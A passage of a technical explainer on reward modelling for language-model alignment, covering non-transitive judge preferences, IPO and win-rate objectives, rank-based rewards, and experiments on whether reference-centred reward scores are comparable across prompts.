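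A further experiment with the smaller reward models matched the number of judge queries. Averaging the judge's probabilities over repeated queries gave 30.1% on AlpacaEval, and taking the majority verdict gave 32.8%, compared with 35.8% for wins against references. But repeated queries about one reference can't provide the information that eight different references do, so a better test would average the judge's probabilities over the same eight references.

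### When preferences run in a circle

Suppose three people rank responses A, B and C to the same prompt. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each person is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

No Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce these preferences, because the score differences around the circle must cancel:

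[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

A preference of two to one has log odds of 0.69, so the three terms should add up to 2.08. If the training data contain each comparison equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 0.5 for every pair.

The error can be larger when some comparisons are missing. If the data compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, the model scores A 1.39 points above C. The sigmoid of that centred score gives A a 0.80 probability of beating C, but only a third of the people prefer A to C.

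A pairwise judge can represent the circle, but then the best response depends on the reference. The last column of the table assumes a reference policy that writes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%.

| Win probability of | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

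When the reference is A, C earns the highest reward. When the reference is C, B does, and when it is B, A does. A developer who kept replacing the reference with the latest winner would cycle through the three responses forever. With a scalar reward model, however, changing the reference never changes the order of the responses.

The version of RRC that compares sampled responses with one another resolves such circles by looking for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. If the judge prefers A to B by 7 votes to 1, B to C by 6 to 2 and C to A by 5 to 3, the ranking A, B, C contradicts eight votes, fewer than any other. Removing this step lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 with the larger one. Counting wins against references doesn't need this step, because it never compares sampled responses with one another, but the choice of references can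 still determine which response scores higher.

### How often judges contradict themselves

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo give consistent preferences. They used the AlpacaEval prompts and existing responses from 20 language models. Each judge compared every pair of responses twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results.

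The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the judgements of three models' responses contradicted one another. In the columns marked "with ties", an average preference between 0.475 and 0.525 counts as a tie.

| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
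| One well ahead of two similar models | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
| Two similar models well ahead of one | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| All similar | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

The higher figures overstate the problem because they include cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. A judge that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly can produce this pattern. If it prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.52 each, it must prefer A to C with probability 0.54, which is outside the range for a tie. Without ties, the only possible contradiction is a circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. At most 2.9% of prompts had one, compared with the 25% expected from random verdicts.

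A judge can produce few circles and still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer response never contradicts itself. Xu and colleagues suggest that fixed biases of this kind explain GPT-3.5-Turbo's low figures without ties.

GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself most often when the three models were of similar quality. Choosing the wrong response matters little in that case, but responses sampled from one policy during training are also likely to be similar.

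Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason first had mixed effects. For the three similar models, the number of prompts on which all three preferences stayed the same when the responses were swapped rose from 217 to 301 out of 805. But the number with circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) also rose, from 23 to 47. Judging each pair in both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions, counted with ties, by 17% to 44% compared with assigning the order at random. GPT-3.5-Turbo had slightly fewer contradictions with random order.

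When GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of responses in both orders, the 20 models' win rates, averaged over all prompts, contained no cycles. When it judged each pair only once, in random order, there was at least one cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

The choice of baseline changed the rankings even when the preferences didn't form a circle. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it actually won 72%. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

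The win rates in *Echo-N1* depart much further from the Bradley–Terry model. Against the SFT model, the trained policy won 65.9% of the time and the original Qwen3-32B won 64.8%, which suggests that the two are almost equal. Against Doubao 1.5 Character, another company's model, the trained policy won 95.5% and Qwen3-32B won 58.7%. When the two were compared directly, the trained policy won 79.9% of the time, while the Bradley–Terry model would predict 51% from their results against the SFT model.

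A judge can produce such departures without contradicting itself on any prompt. If the three rankings in the earlier example came from three prompts instead of three people, the judge would be consistent on each prompt, but the win rates averaged over the prompts would still form a circle.

### Maximising the win probability without Bradley–Terry

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, defined the family of objectives that includes PAR and the log-sigmoid. The member that gives PAR under the Bradley–Terry model also works without scores. Its reward for a response is the average probability of beating a response from a fixed reference policy μ:

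u(y) = E[ p(y beats y′) ], with y′ drawn from μ

Here p can be any set of preferences, including a circular one. In the example above, u is the last column of the table, so C has the highest reward. RRC's count, divided by the number of references, estimates u from the judge's verdicts.

Azar and colleagues also derived identity preference optimisation (IPO), which trains on recorded comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Its loss on a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l is proportional to

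( log[ π(y_w) / π(y_l) ] − log[ π_SFT(y_w) / π_SFT(y_l) ] − 1/(2β) )²

IPO's loss pushes the policy to favour the winner over the loser more than the SFT model does, but only by a fixed amount that depends on β. Suppose people always prefer one of two responses, and both the SFT model and μ write each response half the time. IPO's best policy writes the preferred one 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. DPO's best policy writes it every time, whatever β is.

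The paper also gives an example with four responses, where preferences among the first three form a cycle. The fourth beats each of the others with probability 0.75, while the first beats the second with probability 0.99 but loses to the other two. At β = 0.1, IPO chose the fourth response and DPO chose the first, which the paper attributes to the first response's 0.99 probability of beating the second.

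That explanation does not hold if the data contain every pair equally often. The best Bradley–Terry scores then satisfy

Σ_j σ( r_i − r_j ) = Σ_j p(i beats j)

for every response i, so they rank responses by their total win probability. That total is highest for the fourth response, and DPO's best policy should favour it too when the SFT model writes all four equally often. The reported difference must have come from uneven sampling or some other detail of the experiment.

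IPO resembles a voting method called the Borda count, in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) proves that, with evenly sampled pairs, IPO has a single best policy, which multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its Borda score. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) extends the objective to two kinds of comparison, maximising the probability of being preferred while limiting the probability of being judged more costly.

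With a fixed μ, the objective always gives a definite ranking, but that ranking can change with μ. Another approach is to look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the three-response circle, this policy produces A, B and C equally often, and every response wins exactly half of its comparisons against it. The Nash-MD algorithm searches for such a policy, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* notes that an online version of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD.

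## Does the same score mean the same thing on two prompts?

Only in a narrow sense. If responses to two different prompts both have a win probability of 0.8, the reward model predicts that each would beat its own prompt's reference in 80% of comparisons. The two responses may still differ in quality, and one may be a much more valuable improvement on its reference than the other. Each of these claims needs its own conditions:

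| Claim about two responses with the same win probability | What has to hold on both prompts |
|---|---|
| They are equally likely to beat their references | The reward model's probabilities are correct |
| They are equally good | In addition, the references are equally good, and a point of quality changes the log odds by the same amount |
| They are equally valuable improvements | The probabilities are correct, a point of quality changes the log odds by the same amount, and a point is worth the same |

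Subtracting the reference's reward removes the prompt offset, which is enough to establish the first claim if the reward model is calibrated. It does not help establish the other two claims.

### Calibration on each prompt

A reward model is calibrated if, for example, responses it gives a 0.8 probability of beating the reference do so 80% of the time. A check that pools many prompts can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model predicts 0.8 for a set of coding answers and for an equally large set of poems, but people prefer the coding answers to their references 95% of the time and the poems 65% of the time. The pooled win rate is 80%, even though the same score corresponds to very different win rates on the two kinds of prompt.

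The same score gap can mean different things on two prompts if a model stretches its gaps on some prompts and compresses them on others. Suppose the true log odds that one response beats another are 2 on both prompts, which is a win probability of 0.88. A model that halves the gap on one prompt and multiplies it by 1.5 on the other predicts 0.73 and 0.95. Subtracting the reference score cannot correct this, because it shifts the scores without changing their scale. More comparisons can, because a wrong scale makes the predictions fit people's choices worse, while an offset shared by every response to a prompt does not affect the fit.

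The sigmoid also requires scores that represent log odds. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) examined the Bradley–Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a test with several candidate responses per prompt. It left out two models trained by quantile regression because their outputs cannot be read as log odds. Calibration can also fail during training, as it did in the PAR experiments once the predicted win probability passed about 0.8.

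### A worse response with a higher score

Suppose the reward model is perfectly calibrated and each point of quality, on a scale from 0 to 10, adds exactly 1 to the log odds of winning on every prompt. The references differ in quality:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the new response | 4 | 9 |
| Quality of the reference | 2 | 8 |
| Centred score | 2 | 1 |
| Win probability | 0.88 | 0.73 |

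The mediocre response on prompt A scores higher because its reference is even worse. The scores of two equally good responses can be even further apart. A response of quality 6 would have a win probability of 0.98 on prompt A and 0.12 on prompt B.

Adding each reference's quality back to the centred score would recover the right answers, 4 and 9. But that requires rating the references on a scale that all prompts share, which comparisons within prompts do not provide. Raw scores sometimes contain part of the information about how references compare across prompts, and subtraction removes it. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected responses from a pool covering many prompts, centring shifted the selection towards prompts with worse-rated candidates.

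Wang and colleagues avoid claiming that equal scores mean equal quality, because they judge each response against its own prompt's reference. Some types of reference set a more consistent standard across prompts than others. A canned refusal is about equally harmless whatever the user asks, so harmlessness scores measured against it use nearly the same standard on every prompt. But the 85th percentile of the SFT model's helpfulness rewards can correspond to an excellent answer to an easy question and a wrong answer to a hard one.

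### The size of an improvement and agreement about it

Equal quality gaps can also produce different scores. Suppose the new response is one point better than the reference on each of two prompts. Raters largely agree about what makes a good answer to the first prompt, and each point adds 3 to the log odds. The second is a matter of taste, and each point adds only 0.5.

| | Raters agree | Matter of taste |
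|---|---|---|
| Log odds per point of quality | 3 | 0.5 |
| Win probability for a one-point improvement | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Improvement needed for a win probability of 0.95 | 1.0 point | 5.9 points |

Azar and colleagues define a preference probability as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to the other, so it measures how many people prefer a response rather than how strongly they prefer it. Almost everyone might prefer a response with a typo corrected, even if the correction matters very little. A joke that most people find much funnier than the alternative might win only 62% of comparisons, because the rest dislike that kind of humour.

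A simple model shows where the slope comes from. Each rater perceives the quality of a response plus a personal deviation. If the difference between the two deviations follows a logistic distribution with scale s, the win probability is

P(new response wins) = σ( quality gap / s )

A scale of 1/3 gives the slope of 3 in the table, and a scale of 2 gives the slope of 0.5. The deviations include raters' mistakes as well as their tastes. If few raters check a calculation, a response that corrects a serious error in it may win only slightly more than half of its comparisons.

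The usual training data record which response won each comparison but not by how much, so they do not separate the size of a difference in quality from how consistently raters agree on it. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticises the Bradley–Terry loss for treating all pairs uniformly, however large the difference in quality. Raters could also state how much better the winner is, but their answers would have to mean the same thing on every prompt.

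Even when a reward measures quality correctly, equal increases in it can differ in value. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with three responses to one prompt. The second is much more useful than the first, and the third is barely more useful than the second, but the Bradley–Terry reward rises by the same amount each time. Their log-sigmoid transformation shrinks the later increase if the reference is about as good as the second response. Using it therefore means assuming that value stops growing soon after a response becomes better than the reference. That is plausible for a question with a short factual answer, but less so for a research plan or a difficult piece of code, where a response may be far better than the reference and still could be more useful.

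### What an average win probability rewards

Training on the win probability maximises its average over prompts, and any one prompt can add only so much to that average because a probability can't exceed 1. With 1,000 prompts, increasing the win probability from 0.5 to 1 on one of them raises the average by 0.0005. The average centred score has no such limit, so a gap of 500 points on one prompt would count as much as a half-point improvement on all 1,000.

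The average also counts every win equally, whatever is at stake. Suppose half of the prompts ask for a poem and half ask for the safe dose of a drug. Policy A has improved its poems and policy B its doses:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Win probability on poems | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Win probability on doses | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Plain average | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Average if a dose counts ten times as much as a poem | 0.54 | 0.85 |

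A developer who wants a weighted average has to supply the weights, for example by multiplying the reward on each dose prompt by ten. Repeating those prompts in the training set multiplies the KL penalty as well as the reward, so the best policy stays the same in theory, although a network with limited capacity may still fit the repeated prompts better.

*Preference learning made easy* offers a theoretical defence of win rates. It sets two requirements for an evaluation of a language model. For a single prompt, response and reference, the evaluation must rise with the probability p that people prefer the response. And if someone mixes two models, two sets of prompts or two reference policies in some proportion, the evaluation must be the same mixture of the separate results. The paper proves that only averages of the form

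E[ h(p) ], where h is strictly increasing

satisfy both. The average win probability has this form, and so does the average reward under the Bradley–Terry model, so the theorem doesn't favour either. The choice of h decides which differences in probability count most.

The second requirement also assumes that each prompt's weight equals its frequency, so dangerous or important prompts get no extra weight. This suits the paper's aim of finding evaluations that use only the comparison data, because comparisons don't record the stakes. But it doesn't justify ignoring the stakes when a developer knows them.

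In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) give another argument for win rates. They regard the expected value of a "true" reward as a somewhat artificial target in open-ended tasks such as dialogue, where we observe only which response people prefer, not a numerical quality. They also prove that a reward model can order almost every pair of responses correctly and still lead to a large loss of expected reward.

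For example, suppose one response in 1,000 is worth 100 points and the others are worth between 0 and 1. A reward model that orders the ordinary responses correctly but places the rare ones at random among them gets only about 0.1% of pairs wrong. An ordinary response near the top of its ranking wins about 99.9% of comparisons, but is worth 99 points less than a rare one. If the points measure something real, such as money saved or patients cured, the win rate fails to reflect nearly all of that loss. If they only come from a model fitted to explain people's choices, the loss may mean nothing.

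An average win probability is therefore a sensible goal when prompts matter about equally, when a developer doesn't trust the size of large score gaps, or when the aim is to satisfy as many requests as possible. It also matches common benchmarks, which *Faster WIND* (2024) lists as an advantage of maximising win rate. It suits a medical or legal assistant less well, since a few answers may matter more than all the others together.

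### Ranks within the reference policy's distribution

A single reference is one draw from the many responses that the reference policy could write. Another kind of score uses the whole distribution:

rank(x, y) = P( r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y) ), with y′ drawn from the reference policy

A rank of 0.9 means that 90% of the reference policy's responses to the prompt score no higher than the new one. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* analyses this rank as a reward. *InfAlign* calls it "calibrated reward" and trains policies on it. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO; Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) also trains policies on it. Developers estimate the rank by sampling responses from the reference policy before training and calculating the fraction that score no higher than the new one.

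When ties almost never occur, the ranks of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A response has a rank of at most 0.3 exactly when it is among the lowest-scoring 30% of the reference policy's responses, so 30% of those responses have a rank of at most 0.3. The same holds for any other threshold, whatever the prompt, the policy or the reward model.

Ranks depend only on the order of the scores, so they don't change when every score for a prompt is shifted by the same amount, or when the gaps between scores are stretched or compressed, even by different amounts on different prompts. A rank of 0.9 therefore means the same thing on every prompt: the response scored higher than 90% of the responses it was compared with. The reward model only has to order the responses to each prompt correctly, and doesn't need to produce calibrated probabilities.

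In *InfAlign*, "calibrated" refers to this conversion of scores to ranks, not to agreement with people's choices. To show that reward models are "miscalibrated", the paper plots the scores of 100 responses against their ranks for each of ten helpfulness prompts. For most prompts the points lie well off the diagonal, by an amount that varies with the prompt. But a Bradley–Terry model perfectly calibrated to people's choices would also fail this test, because its scores are log odds, which need not equal ranks. The plot does show that converting scores to ranks changes them differently on different prompts.

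Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, give a reason to prefer ranks. They assume that people always choose the response with the higher reward, so comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards, and average reward becomes an unreliable goal. For instance, a policy whose reward r is always 2 has a lower average than one whose reward is 0 or 5 with equal probability. Replacing r with log(1 + r) gives the first policy the higher average, 1.10 against 0.90, but the order of every pair of responses stays the same, and so do their ranks.

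The argument is weaker under the Bradley–Terry model, where the rate at which raters disagree determines the size of the gap between two rewards. Converting the rewards to ranks discards real information, unless the reward model has estimated the gaps badly.

### What ranks equalise

With the rank as the reward, the normalising constant in the formula for the best policy is the same on every prompt:

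Z = β( exp(1/β) − 1 )

QRPO relies on this. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

β log[ π*(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ] = rank(x, y) − β log Z

so training can adjust the policy until the left side matches the right, using one recorded response at a time. With raw rewards, Z differs between prompts and is very hard to estimate. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that it would take about 10⁴⁰ samples per prompt at β = 0.1 if the rewards followed a standard normal distribution.

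The best policy makes a response more likely than before if its score is above β log Z and less likely if it is below. When scores are ranks, this threshold is the same on every prompt, 0.77 at β = 0.1. For raw rewards that follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the threshold is m + s²/(2β), so it shifts with the mean and spread of each prompt's rewards.

The best policy for the rank reward also has the same win rate and the same KL divergence from the starting model on every prompt, as Gui and colleagues prove. No policy with the same average KL divergence has a higher win rate. At β = 0.1, it beats the starting model 90% of the time on each prompt, at a divergence of 1.30. Sampling nine responses and keeping the highest-scoring one gives almost the same result, a 90% win rate at a divergence of 1.31. These win rates count the response with the higher reward as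 the winner and don't account for disagreement among raters.

Unlike ranks, which ignore the spread of rewards on a prompt, raw rewards let the policy diverge more on prompts where the spread is wider. If the rewards on a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the best policy's divergence on that prompt is s²/(2β²). At β = 1, that is 0.02 when s is 0.2 and 2 when s is 2. The larger divergence is useful if a wide spread means that much depends on the answer, but harmful if the spread only reflects a badly scaled reward model.

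### What ranks discard

Responses with the same rank on two prompts may differ in quality and value, because ranks don't measure how good the reference policy's responses are overall or how far apart they are. If a model almost always names the capital of France correctly, its answers still receive ranks from 0 to 1 based on small differences in wording. If it fails every time on a hard proof, its least bad attempt still ranks near 1.

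Ranks and sigmoids can put the same two responses in opposite orders. In the table, the reference policy's rewards follow a normal distribution on both prompts, and the typical reference response has the average reward.

| | Narrow spread | Wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the reference rewards | 0.1 | 4 |
| New response's reward above the average | 0.2 | 2 |
| Sigmoid against a typical reference | 0.55 | 0.88 |
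| Sigmoid averaged over all references | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Rank | 0.98 | 0.69 |

On the prompt with the narrow spread, the new response scores higher than 98% of the reference policy's responses, but a rater would prefer it to a typical one only 55% of the time. On the other prompt, a rater would prefer the new response to a typical reference 88% of the time, although 31% of the reference policy's responses score higher. Averaging the sigmoid over all the references does not produce a rank, because the sigmoid counts a narrow win as little more than half a point, while a rank counts any win as one point and any loss as zero.

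With tied rewards, the ranks no longer spread evenly, and they depend on how ties are counted. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. By the definition above, a correct answer always ranks 1. A wrong answer ranks 0.95 if the reference policy is right 5% of the time, but 0.05 if it is right 95% of the time, so being correct raises the rank much more on easy prompts. *InfAlign* counts a tie as half a win, which makes the gap between correct and wrong answers 0.5 on every prompt. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate formula for rewards that take only a few values.

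Ranks also stop distinguishing responses once the policy is much better than the reference policy. A response that beats every sampled reference has an estimated rank of 1, and improving it further cannot raise that rank. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest updating the reference policy during training. A sigmoid also flattens, but it depends on how much better the response is than the reference, so a response that only slightly beats the best reference can still score higher if it improves.

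How much a higher rank is worth depends on how people will use the policy. If an application samples four responses and shows the best one, high ranks matter most, and *InfAlign* trains on exp(10 × rank) to emphasise them. If attackers can retry until they get a harmful response, low ranks matter most, and the paper uses −exp(−10 × rank). Compared with the best existing methods, training on these functions raised the best-of-four win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries, and the worst-of-four win rate by up to 5% on harmlessness.

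### Results from training on ranks

The plain rank also worked well in *InfAlign*, which trained PaLM 2 models with PPO and used a larger reward model as the judge. At the same distance from the starting model, training on ranks led to higher win rates on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data than training on raw rewards or with other methods designed to maximise win rate. On Reddit summaries, it matched the best of them. The results were similar to those of GRPO, which also rescales rewards prompt by prompt.

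QRPO's strongest results come from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates after training on two datasets. All the methods used the same reward model. REBEL trains on the raw difference in reward between two responses.

| Method | Magpie-Air (%) | UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 |
| SimPO, a variant of DPO | 49.2 | 47.0 |
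| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 |

With Mistral 7B, QRPO led the best alternative by 0.4 points on Magpie-Air and tied with DPO and SimPO on UltraFeedback. These comparisons change both the training algorithm and the score. QRPO also used only three reference responses per prompt on UltraFeedback and one on Magpie-Air. With one reference, each estimated rank is either 0 or 1, so the gains on Magpie-Air cannot come from finely graded ranks on individual prompts.

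*InfAlign* provides cleaner evidence, because it compares PPO on ranks with PPO on raw rewards. But using ranks changes both the shape of the reward within each prompt and its scale across prompts, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Neither study tested ranks against the sigmoid of a centred score.

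## Do reference-relative scores select better responses across prompts?

Reference-relative scores selected worse responses than raw scores in the most direct test so far. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled responses to many prompts, kept the 30% with the highest scores, and checked their human ratings. Subtracting the mean score of reference responses lowered the average rating of the kept set for all six of their main reward models. The raw scores held some information about which prompts had good responses, and subtraction removed it. How useful that information is depends on whether quality really differs between prompts in the data.

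### What subtraction can gain and lose

Developers select responses across prompts when they have more candidate training data than they want to use. Suppose a pool contains two prompts with two responses each, and a developer keeps two of the four responses. People rate the responses 4 and 3 on prompt A, and 2 and 1 on prompt B. On each prompt, the reference scores halfway between the two responses.

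| Scores used | Responses kept | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores equal to the ratings | Both from prompt A | 3.5 |
| Raw scores with 5 added on prompt B | Both from prompt B | 1.5 |
| Centred scores, in either case | The better one from each prompt | 3.0 |

Subtracting the reference score removes a misleading offset, but it also discards real differences in quality between prompts. Only an experiment can show which effect is larger for a given reward model and dataset.

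### The HelpSteer experiment

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which one annotator rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Each prompt has four responses, so the pool has 1,512 responses and the top 30% is 454 of them. The six reward models have seven to eight billion parameters. Three were trained on pairwise comparisons and three on numerical ratings.

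Two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each wrote six new responses to every prompt to serve as references. The researchers subtracted the mean reward of a prompt's twelve references from the scores of its four rated responses. This left the order of the responses to each prompt unchanged, so it could affect which responses were kept only by changing how many came from each prompt.

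| Reward model | Learned from | Mean rating kept, raw scores | Change after centring | Share of kept set replaced | Mean rating of responses added | Mean rating of responses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | Comparisons | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | Comparisons | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 |
| Tulu 3 | Comparisons | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 |
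| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| URM | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 |
| DPA | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 |

Random selection would give a mean of 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings would give 3.73. Centring therefore removed between about 14% and 75% of the raw scores' gain over random selection. Every 95% confidence interval for the change lies below zero, and the loss appeared at every cut-off from the top 10% to the top 70%.

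The change in the mean rating equals the share of the set replaced times the difference in mean rating between the added and removed responses. For the first model, the change is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. After centring, the third of prompts with the best-rated responses had 29 to 102 fewer places in the set, and the third with the worst-rated responses had 28 to 91 more. Mediocre responses with poor references therefore replaced better responses.

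The researchers also calculated the highest mean rating possible for each model if its ranking within every prompt stayed the same but the ideal number of responses was selected from each prompt. Selections based on raw scores fell 0.36 to 0.48 points short of this maximum. Correcting the rankings within prompts as well would have added at most 0.055 points. Most of the measured shortfall therefore came from selecting too many responses from some prompts and too few from others. These figures treat a single annotator's ratings as the truth, so they include rating noise that no model could predict.

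Two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, gave similar results. Each rated every response ten times, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Centring lowered the mean human rating of the kept responses by 0.10 for Sonnet and 0.22 for Haiku.

Passing the centred score through a sigmoid or log-sigmoid would have selected the same 454 responses, because both functions always rise with the centred score. Averaging the win probabilities against the twelve references, or converting scores to ranks among them, could select a different set, because both depend on how widely the reference scores spread. The experiment did not include either method.

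### Other tasks and other references

The loss also appeared in two other datasets. For one of them, RoSE, the test used 500 news articles with eight summaries each and measured quality as the share of key facts that a summary included. Centring lowered this share for five of the six models, by up to 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the interval for one of the five included zero. For ArmoRM, the share rose by a negligible 0.003.

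IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. With six responses per prompt, for every model, centring reduced the share of kept responses that followed all their instructions by 6 to 11 percentage points. All six responses passed on 218 prompts, and all six failed on 54. The 218 easy prompts alone had enough passing responses to fill the kept set of 974. Selecting by raw score can therefore do well on this measure by favouring easy instructions, which may not be what a developer wants from training data.

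The size of the loss on HelpSteer depended on the reference policy. With only the six Qwen references, the kept set's mean rating was 0.03 to 0.09 lower than with all twelve. With only the six Llama references, it ranged from 0.04 lower to 0.04 higher. Six references from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, gave the smallest losses, from 0.02 for DPA to 0.26 for the first Skywork model. No set of references made the centred selection better than the raw one.

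Subtracting only part of the reference mean didn't help either. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose the fraction on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. The best fraction was zero in every case but one, where it was 0.1. They also fitted the formula

predicted rating = a + b₁ (r − m) + b₂ m

where r is the response's reward and m is the mean reward of its references. If m held only an arbitrary offset, the best b₂ would be close to zero. On prompts not used for fitting, the formula selected responses rated between 0.011 lower and 0.018 higher than the raw scores did, which is no clear improvement.

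A predictor that used only prompt-level information, and so could not distinguish between responses to the same prompt, selected sets rated 3.02 to 3.15, well above the 2.83 expected from random selection. For the two Skywork models, it did better than the centred score alone.

### Why an unconstrained offset can carry information

Bradley–Terry training leaves the offset free, but the trained network still gives each response a score. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tested whether a linear model could learn to predict a language model's average score on a prompt from a numerical representation of the prompt's text alone. They used 4,000 prompts covering coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat. Five language models wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and three Bradley–Terry reward models scored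 them.

On prompts not used for fitting, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variance in mean reward for one reward model, 29% to 45% for another and 22% to 44% for the third. They were less accurate within some categories. On mathematics, several were little better than always guessing the category's average, and one was worse.

This shows that average scores follow a pattern across prompts, but the pattern need not reflect quality. If a reward model deducted a point for every hundred words in the prompt, its scores would also be easy to predict. Hasanaliyev and colleagues used their predictions to send each prompt to the language model with the best expected reward for its cost. This worked well, but it doesn't test whether scores are comparable between prompts, because it compares models on the same prompt, where the offset cancels.

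The paper offers two explanations for the pattern and calls them speculation. Preference datasets usually contain many prompts with only a few responses each, which may lead a network to use one scale for all prompts because that makes generalising easier. Some kinds of response, such as refusals, may also lose comparisons on most prompts, which would give different prompts a common low point.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that, across HelpSteer prompts, the models' mean scores correlated with the mean human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. When they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction and scored the responses again, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. This suggests that the models needed to see each response with its own prompt, and that general features of the text, such as its style, were not enough.

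Those correlations compare scores and ratings of the same four responses, so they partly reflect how good those particular responses were. When the scores came from two of the responses and the ratings from the other two, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31. The human ratings of the two halves correlated at only 0.38, which limits how high the models' correlation could be.

Raw scores also vary between prompts in ways that have little to do with quality. In one comparison on single-turn prompts from HelpSteer2, a later dataset, all 17 scoring models gave lower average scores to responses to longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings hardly differed between longer and shorter prompts.

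### Training the average score for each prompt

A developer can also train the offset instead of removing it. Suppose a prompt has n responses, and let e_j be the reward of response j minus its human rating. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

(1/n) Σ e_j² = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

Here ē is the mean error, r̄ the mean reward and h̄ the mean rating for the prompt. The first term on the right penalises wrong gaps between responses, and the second penalises a wrong average for the prompt.

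Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of a reward model on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each. One used the correct mean ratings, one used mean ratings shuffled between prompts, and one omitted the last term, which leaves the offset free as in Bradley–Terry training. They trained each version five times, with otherwise identical settings and data. The table shows the results on 1,123 other prompts, where random selection would give a mean rating of 2.85.

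| Model size and mean ratings used | Mean rating of the top 30% | Accuracy on pairs within a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion, shuffled | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion, omitted | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion, correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion, shuffled | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion, omitted | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At both sizes, the version with correct means selected the best set in all five runs. The version without the term was the most accurate within prompts, so a benchmark of within-prompt comparisons would have ranked it first. The version without the term is also a fairer control than the one with shuffled means, because shuffled means train the model on false information.

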